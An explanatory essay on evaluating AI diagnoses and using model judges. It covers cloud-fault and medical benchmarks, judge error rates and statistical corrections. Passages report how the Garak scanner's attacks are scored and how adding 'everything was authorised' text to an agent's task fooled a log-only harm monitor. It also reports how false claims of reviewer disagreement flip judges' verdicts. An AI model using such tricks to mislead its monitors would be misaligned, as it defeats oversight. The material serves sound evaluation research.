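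Tests often measure something that tends to accompany a correct diagnosis, rather than correctness itself. A wrong diagnosis can match the reference label (the answer the test treats as true) if the label is also wrong. It can lead to a repair that works, since a restart often fixes the problem whatever the cause. It can be well supported, for example if an engineer sees a certificate expiry warning and a failed connection and blames the certificate, when the real cause is a mistyped address. It can also sound plausible, because a fluent model can write a plausible diagnosis without checking anything. A diagnosis can also be correct by luck, as when a technician who always blames the certificate does so on the day it expires.

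A record of the conversation alone has an evidence gap, as with the two shops that left identical logs. A developer could close part of that gap by logging the certificate's expiry date and the server's clock. A rule could then determine whether the certificate had expired, but not whether that stopped the checkout. For example, the shop may have moved to a new gateway last month and let the old one's certificate lapse. The assistant would then be right that the old certificate had expired but wrong that this stopped the checkout.

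### Breaking a system on purpose

Engineers can investigate a real failure and write down what they think caused it, but this is slow and they may be mistaken. Test authors therefore often create the failure themselves, so that they already know the cause. This is called fault injection. For example, a developer at the shop could install an expired certificate in a test copy of the checkout and ask the assistant what is wrong.

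This only works if the injected fault really causes the failure. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cloud-OpsBench*, describe a benchmark that checks this for each of its 754 cases. The faults are in two demonstration applications, an online shop and a larger train-booking service. Both run on Kubernetes, software that distributes the parts of an application over many computers and restarts parts that fail. A group of AI agents builds each case as follows:

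1. They restore a clean copy of the application and confirm that it works.
2. They inject the fault.
3. They check that the fault is active in the intended component and has the expected effects there and, where relevant, elsewhere.
4. Software saves the responses to the diagnostic queries that the benchmark supports, so that every system under test can investigate the same incident.

The third step matters because Kubernetes can hide a fault. For example, if someone marks one computer as unavailable for new work, Kubernetes may use another. Wang and colleagues rejected 46 of 800 planned cases because the cases didn't produce stable or diagnosable symptoms.

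Each case has a reference label with two fields, the faulty component and the fault type. The system under test must choose both from lists that it receives, so a deterministic evaluator can compare its choices with the label:

joint accuracy = diagnoses with the right component and the right fault type / all cases

Across the eleven models tested, joint accuracy averaged 59 per cent on the shop and 49 per cent on the train-booking service. The best results were 78 per cent on the shop and 68 per cent on the train-booking service. GPT-5 found the right component in 86 per cent of the shop cases but got both fields right in only 68 per cent, because different faults in the same component can produce similar symptoms.

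The fixed lists that make scoring easy also make the task easier. An engineer investigating a slow service doesn't normally get a list of 57 possible faults that includes "artificial delay". The lists also have no entry for a fault nobody thought of. So the rule can reliably score these cases, but the scores may poorly predict how the same models would handle an unfamiliar failure.

### Location, type and the path between them

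*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell et al., 2026) tested six open models on a simpler version of the task. The models received alerts already extracted from the logs and a map of how the application's parts depend on one another. Each failure had one known cause. Over 48,000 runs, the models had to rank three hypotheses, each with a location, a fault type and the path by which the fault had spread.

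Qwen 3 32B had the best joint accuracy on both applications tested. For each application, the table shows the model's first hypotheses in its best-performing set-up.

| | Right location | Right type | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroSS | 36% | 42% | 31% |
| Random guessing | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Online Boutique | 10% | 10% | 3.5% |
| Random guessing | 2% | 7% | 0.1% |

The separate scores can make a system look more useful than it is. An engineer who knows only that some component has a memory problem, or only that something is wrong with the payment service, still has to work out the rest of the diagnosis. Online Boutique was harder partly because it has more components and fault types. All six models are fairly small or old, so these rates are weak evidence of what current leading models can do.

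Riddell and colleagues also scored the paths with a rule, which checked that each path followed real connections in the application but not that the fault took that path. A path could therefore pass even if it started in the wrong place. With one set-up, 72 per cent of Llama 3.3's first hypotheses for MicroSS had a valid path, but only 23 per cent named the right location and type.

To evaluate the reasoning, the researchers listed 16 kinds of failure, such as inventing evidence or settling too early on one hypothesis, and used GPT-5 as a judge to look for them in 3,073 runs. Two authors then checked 30 of the runs and reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The researchers don't make clear whether this compares the two authors with each other or with the judge. Thirty runs is also a small sample for 16 categories, some of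 which were rare.

Some of the failures were associated with wrong answers. For example, a correct diagnosis was at least 45 per cent less likely when the judge found that a model had settled too early on one hypothesis. The poor reasoning may not have caused the wrong answers, since hard cases could cause both.

### The right cause on missing evidence

Cloud-OpsBench also records which facts an investigation has to establish. One of its faults concerns labels. A service in Kubernetes finds the programs that do its work by looking for a particular label, and it finds none if someone mistypes the label. The investigation should establish these facts:

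- *M*₁: the service has found no programs.
- *M*₂: the service is looking for a certain label.
- *M*₃: the programs have a different label.
- *M*₄: the configuration file shows both labels.

The evidence is complete if *M*₁ ∧ [*M*₄ ∨ (*M*₂ ∧ *M*₃)], so an agent must see that the service has found nothing and then see both labels, either in one file or separately. A program can check this against the logged tool results.

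In one run, an agent saw that a service was looking for programs with the label `shipping_service` and had found none. It correctly reported a mismatch, but it had never checked the programs' label, which was `shippingservice`. In another run, an agent saw that the slowest responses from a product catalogue took about 4 seconds, up from about 2 milliseconds. It correctly blamed an artificial delay in the code without opening the code, where someone had inserted a three-second pause.

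GPT-5 gave the right component and fault type on incomplete evidence in 33.1 per cent of the shop cases and 29.4 per cent of the train-booking cases. These cases made up nearly half of its correct diagnoses in the shop and more than two fifths in the train-booking service. Qwen3-14B collected all the required evidence but still gave the wrong diagnosis in 21.7 per cent of the shop cases.

These figures depend on the list of required facts, which might leave out a valid way to reach the answer. Wang and colleagues therefore read a random sample of 100 diagnoses from three models, choosing from those that were correct but that the program had marked as incomplete. In 5, the model had established the cause in a valid way that the list didn't include. In 73, it had stopped at a revealing error message without tracing it to its source. In the other 22, the evidence still fitted more than one fault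 and the model guessed.

Most of these diagnoses weren't lucky in the ordinary sense, because an error message can be a good clue. But even the 22 guesses were correct, because a diagnosis is correct if it names the actual cause, however anyone found it. Checking that a diagnosis is also well founded requires a separate test of the path that led to it. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), an analysis of 5,000 investigations by AI agents, similarly found that agents that correctly located a fault often hadn't worked out how it spread from one service to the next.

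Repeating a test helps show whether a correct diagnosis was luck. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026) ran agents several times on the same computer failures. An agent using Gemini 3 Flash found the cause at least once in 89 per cent of the scenarios, but in every run in only 51 per cent. Consistency doesn't prove understanding either, since a technician who blames the certificate for every failure is also consistent.

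### Names and reasons in free text

If a diagnosis doesn't have to come from a fixed list, even the name of the faulty component can be hard to match. Kubernetes adds generated characters to many names. In a traffic overload that Jha and colleagues describe, the reference label lists `load-generator-pod-1`, but the running program might be called `load-generator-c7cbc4c99-xyz12`, so an exact match would reject the right answer.

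The reference label therefore includes a pattern, `load-generator-.*`, which accepts any name that begins with `load-generator-`. It also lists aliases, because several Kubernetes objects represent the same service and an engineer could reasonably name any of them. Patterns and aliases are explicit rules, so a deterministic evaluator could do much of this matching if the author foresees every acceptable name.

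The reason is harder to check. In this scenario, someone changed a setting, and the program that read it generated more traffic. A diagnosis might describe any part of that sequence in its own words. Jha and colleagues gave the names and reasons to a model judge, which scored each reason 1 if it meant the same as the reference, 0.5 if it was similar but missed an important detail, and 0 if it was wrong or absent. If the reference says that a particular feature was switched on in a settings file, "the settings file was updated" gets 0.5 because it doesn't identify the feature, which an engineer needs to know to undo the change.

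Word overlap isn't a good substitute for judging whether a diagnosis is correct. In *BenchTrace*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked two models to explain in one sentence what had gone wrong in another agent's run.

| | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with the reference | 0.339 | 0.330 |
| Model judge | 0.597 | 0.754 |
| Right failure type, chosen from a list | 0.451 | 0.558 |

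Qwen scored only slightly higher than GPT-4.1 on word overlap. GPT-4.1 was well ahead in the judge's scores and in the comparison of failure types, which needs no judge. This is some evidence that the judge detected a real difference that the overlap score missed. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had also helped to write the reference annotations, so it may have favoured explanations like its own. That wouldn't explain GPT-4.1's lead on failure types, although Claude had helped to label those too.

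### Where medical labels come from

Doctors can't give patients diseases to test a diagnostic system, so the reference label has to come from somewhere else. A biopsy or a blood culture may provide it within days. For other conditions, researchers follow patients over time. They might count a headache as harmless, for example, if no serious cause appears within six months. If no single test is good enough, a panel of experts may review the case and agree on a label. If a patient dies, an autopsy can show what the doctors missed.

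Biopsy, follow-up and expert panels can all give the wrong diagnosis. A biopsy needle can miss the tumour, a patient may recover from a disease that nobody identified, and the experts on a panel can disagree. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) compared the readings of 115 pathologists with labels agreed by three experts. The pathologists matched the label 75.3 per cent of the time overall, but only 48 per cent for atypia, in which cells look abnormal but aren't cancerous. The three experts were unanimous on only 75 per cent of the cases before they discussed them.

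A panel's label therefore depends partly on where the panel chose to draw the line between diagnoses. A system that disagrees with the label on atypia may be wrong, or it may match the initial diagnosis of one of the three experts.

Autopsies show how often the recorded diagnosis is wrong, at least among patients who die. *Changes in Rates of Autopsy-Detected Diagnostic Errors Over Time* (Shojania, Burton and colleagues, 2003) reviewed 53 sets of autopsies. In the median set, doctors had missed a main disease or the primary cause of death in 23.5 per cent of cases. But doctors tend to request autopsies when they are unsure of the diagnosis, which raises the error rate. The paper estimates that a modern American hospital would find such errors in 8.4 per cent of deaths if it autopsied every patient who died, and in 24.4 per cent of autopsies if it autopsied the usual 5 per cent.

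Wrong labels make a score a less reliable measure of correct diagnosis. If 10 of 100 labels are wrong, a system that is always right scores at most 90, while one that repeats every mistake in the labels scores 100, even if the rule compares each diagnosis with its label perfectly. With fault injection, the author can reduce this problem by checking that the fault took effect, but the labels in a medical benchmark include any errors its doctors made.

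### Three hundred difficult cases

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft benchmark that tries to reproduce how doctors reach a diagnosis. It uses 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published for teaching. The doctor or AI system begins with a short summary and has to ask questions and order tests before giving a diagnosis in free text. A language model with access to the case answers the questions. If the case doesn't mention a test that was ordered, this model makes up a result that fits the rest of the case.

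A second model scores the final diagnosis against the published one, using a rubric written by physicians. Scores run from 1 for a completely wrong answer to 5 for one that covers the whole reference diagnosis. An answer counts as correct if it scores at least 4, which allows for minor omissions. The rubric covers the disease, its cause, its place in the body and how specific the answer is, with particular attention to whether a difference would change the patient's treatment.

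The researchers compared a sample of the judge's verdicts with those of physicians and found that they largely agreed. This suggests that the judge can tell whether two diagnoses mean the same thing, but it can't show that the published diagnosis was right, because the physicians and the judge both used that diagnosis as the reference.

Microsoft's system, which used OpenAI's o3 model, diagnosed 80 per cent of the cases correctly, and 85.5 per cent when cost was no concern. Practising physicians averaged 20 per cent on a subset of recent cases, but they weren't allowed to look anything up or consult a colleague, as they normally would. The journal also chooses unusual cases with a known diagnosis. In a clinic, many patients have something common or get better before anyone finds out what was wrong, so the benchmark can't measure how often a system would diagnose a rare disease in someone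 who doesn't have it.

### Symptoms, and causes that act together

A component often reports an error caused by a fault in another component. In the train-booking service, agents sometimes blamed the services whose logs contained database errors, although the fault was in the database those services shared. Riddell and colleagues call this mistake confused provenance.

In the judge's results, runs that contained this mistake were more likely to include a correct diagnosis. The researchers explain that every run had to give three hypotheses and counted as correct if any of them was right. A model could therefore name the true cause first and then blame a symptom to fill the list. An evaluator that accepts any correct item in a list wrongly passes a diagnosis that would also send an engineer to the wrong place.

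Sometimes two faults together cause a failure. The shop might have a main gateway with an expired certificate and a backup gateway with a mistyped address. Checkout would work if either gateway did, so it fails only because both are broken. The diagnosis "The certificate has expired" is then true but incomplete. It may be enough for an engineer who wants to get checkout running within the hour, but not for one who wants the backup to work next time.

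A rule can score such cases if the label lists both faults. Precision is the share of the named causes that are right, and recall is the share of the real causes that the diagnosis names. A common way to combine them is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A diagnosis that names only the certificate, when there are two causes, has a precision of 1, a recall of 1/2 and an F1 of 2/3. Jha and colleagues use these measures for their scenarios. Riddell and colleagues studied only single faults, and each case in Cloud-OpsBench has only one, so scores on those two benchmarks don't measure how well a system handles joint causes.

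### Whether a successful repair proves the diagnosis

An engineer might object that a test can ignore the diagnosis and use a rule to check whether the system recovered. On this view, if replacing the certificate gets checkout working, the certificate must have been the problem.

In *SREGym* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents diagnose and repair live faults, repairs succeeded 68 to 89 per cent of the time, depending on the agent, when the agent's first diagnosis was right. They still succeeded 22 to 62 per cent of the time when it was wrong.

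Not all of those repairs were lucky. The benchmark didn't tell agents whether their diagnosis was right, but some noticed that the fault persisted, formed a new hypothesis and tried again. One agent averaged 3.82 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a right one. In other cases, the agent recognised a familiar symptom and fixed the fault with a standard remedy, without understanding the cause. The percentages count both kinds of repair together, so they don't show how often a repair works while the agent still has the wrong diagnosis.

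An agent's recovery is weak evidence that its first diagnosis was correct. Suppose the first diagnosis is right half the time, and the agent recovers 80 per cent of the time after a right diagnosis and 40 per cent of the time after a wrong one. The first diagnosis was then right in 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2), or about 67 per cent, of recoveries. A test that treated every recovery as proof of a correct first diagnosis would wrongly pass about one in three recoveries.

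A repair can also work only temporarily. In an example from Jha and colleagues, a sale brings extra traffic to a website, and a downstream database runs out of memory. Restarting the database helps only until its memory fills up again, because the traffic is still high. A check five minutes after the restart would pass, even though the database might fail again by the next morning. Similarly, if a patient takes antibiotics for a cold and feels better a week later, that doesn't show the antibiotics worked, because most people with a cold feel better by then anyway.

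Fixing either of the two broken gateways restores checkout, so a working checkout doesn't show that the diagnosis found both faults. If either fault alone had been enough to stop checkout, a correct repair of one would have seemed to fail.

A repair is better evidence for a diagnosis if it changes only one thing. Installing a new certificate usually means restarting the gateway, and the restart might clear a stuck connection that was the real fault. The engineer can restart the gateway with the old certificate first. If checkout still fails, but works after another restart with the new certificate, the restart alone probably didn't fix it. The engineer can also put the old certificate back and see whether checkout fails again, though few shops would try this outside a test copy because it could stop customers from paying.

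## What a model judge can decide, and how often it errs

A model judge can often recognise a statement in wording that no rule anticipated, so it narrows the interpretation gap. It can't close an evidence gap without the missing facts.

### From a record to a verdict

Suppose a developer at the shop wants to know how often the assistant's replies give away the refund limit. The developer could set up a judge like this:

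1. Software copies the refund instruction, the customer's message and the assistant's reply into a prompt.
2. The prompt adds a rubric: "Answer 1 if the reply conveys, in any words, that refunds above roughly 200 euros need approval. Answer 0 if it only mentions that there are rules about refunds."
3. The judge writes its verdict in a fixed format, such as `{"label": 1, "reason": "..."}`, and a program extracts the label.
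4. People label a sample of the same replies without knowing the judge's verdicts, and the developer compares the two sets of labels.

A model judge suits an interpretation gap because the prompt contains everything needed to answer the question. It could not determine whether the payment gateway's certificate had really expired, only whether the diagnosis sounded plausible. In a similar case, two judges approved an answer about a wiki page that the agent had never opened.

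Comparing the judge with people may not expose this problem. If the people also see only the conversation, they may also find the diagnosis plausible, and the judge then gets a high score for agreeing with them about something neither they nor the judge could check.

### The same replies under two evaluators

Garak is an open-source program that scans language models for weaknesses. It sends attack prompts to a model, and an evaluator labels each attack as successful or failed based on the model's reply. About 82 per cent of Garak's built-in evaluators are rules, such as searches for refusal phrases.

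Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, ran 25 of Garak's attack categories three times against each of three models, which gave them about 23,000 pairs of prompts and replies. They labelled every pair twice, once with Garak's own evaluators and once with a model judge, Grok 4.1, that had a general rubric for attack success. Then they calculated a disagreement rate for each category:

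*D* = pairs that the two evaluators label differently / all pairs

The rate ranged from 1.3 per cent to 97 per cent across the 25 categories, and was above 5 per cent in 22 of them and above 50 per cent in six. Both evaluators labelled the same replies, so the differences came from the evaluators, not the models under attack.

Disagreement alone doesn't show which evaluator is right, so the researchers added a verifier, GPT-5.2, for the 22 categories. Its prompt contained the attack's goal, the attack and the reply. The verifier had to identify the behaviour the attack was meant to trigger, check the reply for that behaviour, and return 1 or 0 with a short justification. The researchers also warned it in the prompt that an attack hasn't failed if the reply contains a refusal phrase but still gives the requested information.

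Measured against the verifier's labels, accuracy was 72 per cent for Garak's evaluators and 89 per cent for the judge. The averages conceal large differences between categories:

| Attack category | Garak's evaluator | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| MalwareGen | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| Topic | 51.2% | 59.5% |
| Leak Replay | 88.0% | 79.0% |

Garak's evaluators did better in four categories, including Leak Replay, which tests whether a model reproduces text from its training data. String matching suits that test if the evaluator has the text. When Erez and colleagues replaced Garak's evaluators one by one, accuracy peaked at 89.9 per cent after 17 replacements and then fell slightly. Neither evaluator did well on Topic. Erez and colleagues suggest that when both do poorly, the category's definition of success may be ambiguous.

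All these accuracies measure agreement with another language model, the verifier, which may share some of the judge's mistakes. To check the verifier, the first author labelled 200 replies, and the verifier agreed on 93 per cent of them. In 10 of the 14 disagreements, the verifier labelled the attack successful and the author did not. If the verifier is wrong 7 per cent of the time and every error favoured the judge, the true accuracies would be about 79 per cent for Garak's evaluators and 82 per cent for the judge. So the judge is probably better, but the true gap could be smaller than the measured 17 points. One person's labels for 200 replies are also weak evidence of the verifier's accuracy on 23,000.

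*When Scanners Lie* also claims that reported attack success rates can vary by up to 33 points either way. It gets this range by adding and subtracting the share of replies on which the judge and the verifier disagreed, and nobody observed a difference that large. If the two disagree on 33 of 100 replies, the attack success rates they produce differ by 33 points only when every disagreement goes in the same direction. Otherwise, some of the disagreements cancel out.

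### Sensitivity, specificity and kappa

A single accuracy figure combines two kinds of error, and a developer usually needs to know them separately. If the judge's job is to flag bad replies, and people have labelled a sample, then:

- sensitivity = bad replies that the judge flags / all bad replies
- specificity = good replies that the judge doesn't flag / all good replies

A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85 misses 10 of every 100 bad replies and wrongly flags 15 of every 100 good ones.

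Agreement can also look impressive when bad replies are rare. If 5 per cent of the shop's replies reveal the refund limit, a program that always answers "no" agrees with people 95 per cent of the time without detecting anything. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two evaluators would reach by chance if each kept to its own overall rate of flagging:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. For the program that always answers "no", both are 0.95, so kappa is 0. Erez and colleagues report a kappa of 0.85 for their verifier. With 93 per cent agreement, this implies that chance alone would have produced about 53 per cent:

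(0.93 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) ≈ 0.85

### A policy in other words

A judge that is accurate on average may still change its verdict when nothing relevant has changed. Weng, Feng and Xie tested this in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) by rewording the policy that a judge applies to the log of an agent's run. Some rewrites changed the sentence structure, some replaced "must not" with "is prohibited from", and some moved the exceptions to the front. Three people compared the versions and accepted a rewrite only if they all agreed that it kept the policy's meaning on six points, such as scope and exceptions.

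Judges also change some verdicts when the prompt stays exactly the same, so the researchers subtracted that rate:

excess flips = verdicts changed by rewording − verdicts changed by repetition

For comparison, they also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which ought to change many verdicts.

| Judge | Changed by repetition | Excess flips from rewording | Changed by a lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|
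| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Some models were again affected more than the average. Moving the exceptions changed an extra 9.1 per cent of DeepSeek's verdicts, including some on clear cases to which no exception applied. Altering the sentence structure changed an extra 10.4 per cent of Gemini's verdicts.

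In Weng and colleagues' figures, the lenient policy changed several times as many verdicts as the meaningless changes did, and nearly all of those went from "unsafe" to "safe", as they should. These figures don't really support their conclusion that judges respond about as strongly to meaningless changes in a policy as to real ones. But the meaningless changes still altered a few per cent of verdicts, which is enough to matter if a developer rewrites the rubric between two versions of an assistant and then compares their scores.

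GPT-5.6 Sol, the only leading model in the test, had no excess flips. The researchers still count 31 per cent of its changed verdicts as unreasonable, because they occurred on clear cases after a harmless rewrite. Since rewording changed no more of its verdicts than repetition did, most of these are probably ordinary run-to-run variation, which a developer can reduce by taking a majority vote over several runs.

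### Pressure without evidence

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study by researchers at Meta, tested nine leading models on 14 judging tasks, such as deciding whether a reply was unsafe or whether a text was AI-generated. Repeating the question, adding random characters to the prompt or reversing the order of two arguments changed 2 to 9 per cent of verdicts, depending on the model. Scripted challenges after the verdict, such as a false claim that three independent reviewers disagreed, changed 25 to 71 per cent. When another language model argued with the judge over ten turns, adapting its arguments as it went, 62 to 91 per cent of verdicts changed.

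Where correct labels existed, 56 to 63 per cent of verdict changes under scripted pressure moved away from the label, as did 70 per cent under adaptive pressure. Pressure may not push judges towards wrong answers in particular, since a judge that is right 60 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question and then changes its mind at random will also lose more correct verdicts than it gains. But the results give no reason to think that arguing with a judge makes it more accurate.

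The researchers chose borderline items, which raised the rates. On 100 unselected items from one dataset, the scripted challenges changed verdicts 5 to 13 percentage points less often, but the adaptive persuader changed them about as often as on the borderline items. The researchers didn't put people under the same pressure, so there is no human rate for comparison.

Most judges give one verdict and never receive a reply, so the relevant figure for them is 2 to 9 per cent. The higher rates would matter if, for example, the shop let customers appeal to a judge when it refused a refund. A customer might then change the verdict by claiming that three managers support the refund, even though this adds no fact to the record.

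### What judges overlook

Accuracy also depends on the kind of mistake a judge has to find. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave seven judges pairs of answers, one correct and one with a planted error. On 245 hard items, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the better answer 92.4 per cent of the time when the other contained a made-up fact, but only 59.2 per cent of the time (guessing would give 50) when the other left out an important qualification.

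At least one of the judges had got each of these items wrong, so the rates are lower than they would be on ordinary answers. On 139 other items, which Li and colleagues built without regard to the judges' errors, the two judges best at noticing omissions were among the three worst overall. Only 30 of those items involved omissions, and several of the models are old, so the ranking is uncertain. A judge's overall accuracy may still differ from its accuracy on the mistake a test author cares about. The shop's advice to pay by bank transfer is useful only with the noon deadline, and a judge that is poor at noticing omissions might pass a reply that leaves the deadline out.

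### Giving a judge access to the environment

A judge can't make up for missing evidence by reading more carefully, but access to more evidence might help. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) tested this by comparing three judges that used the same model and definition of harm within each environment and differed only in what they could observe. One judge received the log of an agent's run and the agent's final message. Another received neither, but could inspect the files, settings or websites that the agent left behind. The third had both kinds of evidence.

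Their example resembles the pairs of identical records. An agent emails slides to a group, as its user asked. The log looks harmless, but the group includes an address outside the company. A judge with only the log can't detect the outside address, but one that can query the group's membership finds it immediately.

Two sets of runs, in a file system and a browser, contained 66 confirmed harms. A third set, OS-Harm, had 61 harmful and 86 harmless runs on which two separate judges both gave a verdict. "Either" means that at least one of the two judges reported harm.

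| | Log only | Environment only | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, file system and browser | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| Sensitivity, OS-Harm | 67% | 64% | 77% |
| False alarms, OS-Harm | 6 of 86 | 14 of 86 | 15 of 86 |

Access to the environment helped a lot when the harm had changed something there. It helped less in OS-Harm, where an agent could do harm by obeying a malicious instruction without leaving a trace in the environment. People had also labelled the OS-Harm runs from the logs, which may have favoured the log judge. Some of the "false alarms" could be harms that the labels missed.

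Even together, the two judges missed 18 of the 127 harms. In one case, a program that recorded keystrokes had not yet produced any output when the judge ran. In another, the agent had deleted files, and the judge couldn't distinguish a deleted file from one that had never existed. A copy of the file list from before the run would have made the deletions detectable.

A single judge with both the log and the environment did slightly worse than the two separate judges combined, although the difference was only one or two runs in the file system and the browser. It also investigated less, and that difference was clearer. On the same 150 OS-Harm runs, it averaged 12.6 tool calls, compared with 24.1 for the judge that had only the environment. A judge with access to the facts may not check them if the log already contains an account of them.

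The log can also be misleading because the agent writes part of it. In one test, the researchers kept the agent's actions the same but added text to its task saying that everything was authorised. The log judge then caught the harm in 1 of 6 runs instead of 4, while the environment judge caught all 6 both times. Six runs are too few to establish the effect. The main comparison is also small, with one agent model per environment and no repeated verdicts.

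### Correcting a measured rate

A developer who knows how often a judge errs can correct the overall rate it reports. Suppose the judge flags 30 per cent of 1,000 replies, and has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85. Let *p* be the share of replies it flags and *θ* the true share of bad replies. The flagged replies consist of bad ones that it caught and good ones that it flagged by mistake:

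*p* = sensitivity × *θ* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *θ*)

Solving for *θ* gives:

*θ* = (*p* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*θ* = (0.30 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.75 = 20 per cent

We can check this by counting. If 200 of the 1,000 replies are bad, the judge flags 180 of them and 120 of the 800 good ones, for a total of 300. The correction doesn't identify which of the 300 are good, so it is useful for reporting a rate but not for deciding what to do about a particular reply.

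*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the judge's error rates and the share of flagged replies.

The uncertainty in the error rates can be the larger of the two. Suppose the developer estimated those rates from 100 bad and 100 good replies. By a standard approximation, the 95 per cent interval for the true rate then runs from about 11 to 29 per cent. Treating the error rates as exact would narrow that interval to between 16 and 24 per cent. An interval around the uncorrected 30 per cent would run from 27 to 33 per cent and exclude the corrected estimate.

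In this example, most of the interval's width comes from uncertainty about the specificity, because most replies are good and a small error in the false-alarm rate affects all of them. Labelling more good replies would narrow the interval most. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* proposes a way to choose how many good and bad replies to label that accounts for this.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to real data. A model judged whether items from different reviewers of the same paper were similar. Its sensitivity was 61/70 and its specificity 91/94, and the study used these rates to correct the model's verdicts on 65,704 pairs. To get an interval, the study repeated the calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing a new sample of the 82 papers and new values for the two rates, and kept the middle 95 per cent of the results.

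### When the correction fails

The formula can give impossible answers. If the judge flags only 10 per cent of replies, the estimate is (0.10 + 0.85 − 1) / 0.75, or about −7 per cent. A judge with a specificity of 0.85 should flag 15 per cent even if every reply is good, so either the count was low by chance or the specificity is wrong for these replies. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* sets such estimates to zero, which removes the negative number without explaining what caused it.

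*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the method assumes the judge is better than guessing. If it is only slightly better, with a sensitivity of 0.55 and a specificity of 0.50, the formula divides by 0.05, so a change of one percentage point in the share of flagged replies moves the estimate by 20 points.

*Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines judges of agents that handle customers' transactions, describes a batch of conversations in which the judge flagged nothing. A flagged rate of zero can't be corrected for the judge's errors, because it could mean that the replies were all good or that the judge always misses the kind of fault they contain. Only independent human labels can distinguish the two. The judge had found about a fifth of the known failure patterns, but that fraction couldn't be used as its sensitivity, since the flagged rate counted individual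 turns of conversation and one pattern may occur in many turns.

The most serious failure is also the easiest to overlook, because the result can look perfectly reasonable. It occurs when the developer measured the error rates on different material. Suppose the specificity of 0.85 came from an old version of the assistant that gave short, plain replies. The new version hedges more, and the judge wrongly flags a quarter of its good replies, so the specificity is now 0.75. If the judge flags 30 per cent of them, the true rate is:

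(0.30 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.65 ≈ 8 per cent

With the old specificity, the developer would report 20 per cent. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about reusing error rates measured on one model's outputs for another's. Similarly, the probabilities that some judges report can become unusable after a change of task, even if the judges still rank answers in the right order (*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, 2026).

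Another method, PPI++, doesn't need the sensitivity or specificity. People label a random sample of the replies under test, and the judge labels both that sample and the rest:

estimate = bad replies in the sample according to people + *λ* × (share flagged in the rest − share flagged in the sample)

Suppose people find that 22 per cent of the sample is bad, and the judge flags 32 per cent of the sample but 30 per cent of the rest. The sample was probably slightly worse than average, so the method lowers the estimate by *λ* times the 2-point difference. If *λ* is 0.7, the estimate becomes 22 − 0.7 × 2, or 20.6 per cent. The method sets *λ* to the value that makes the estimate most precise. If *λ* is zero, the judge's flags have no effect on the estimate.

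A poor judge distorts the comparison less here, because its errors affect both shares and largely cancel out. But people have to label a new sample each time the shop changes its assistant.

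## Replacing the property with an observable contract

When test authors can't check the property they care about, they can check a narrower claim instead. For example, since no rule can determine from the shop's log whether the assistant was sincere when it refused to refund 350 euros, the author can use a simple rule to check whether the refunds table gained a row. An observable contract is a narrower claim that the author states before the run and that a rule can check against named evidence. The author states it beforehand because anyone choosing a claim afterwards could pick one that the run happened to satisfy.

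### The parts of a contract

For large refunds, the shop could write this contract:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A customer asks for more than 200 euros back. |
| Required condition | Any refund above 200 euros from this conversation has a manager's approval for the same order. |
| Admissible evidence | The refunds and approvals tables, copied from the payment database |
| Time limit | From the request until one hour after the conversation ends |
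| Scope of the conclusion | Payouts from this conversation, but not the reason for a refusal |

If no customer in a test suite asks for a large refund, every run passes and the shop learns nothing about large refunds. The developer should therefore report passes as a share of the runs in which the trigger, here a request for a large refund, occurred.

Triggers become harder to write when a procedure has branches. A refund procedure might require an eligibility check only before an approval, and other steps only after a rejection. *ContractEval* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) works out which steps apply to a request before checking the log. The study took 200 correct runs of ten written procedures and broke each run in six ways, for example by leaving out a required step or reversing two steps. The best model judge that could read the log missed 29.0 per cent of the broken runs. Even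 with the full plan of required steps, GPT-5.4 passed 157 of the 200 runs with a missing step.

A program that compared the required steps with the observed ones found every planted failure. This mainly shows the scoring works, because people had checked both lists of steps beforehand. When a language model extracted the observed steps from the log, the program identified the kind of failure correctly in about 90 per cent of cases. It also marked some correct runs as failures, because the model had listed steps that never happened.

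Evidence has to come from a source that could contradict the assistant. If its own messages counted, the assistant could satisfy the refund contract by writing that no money had gone out.

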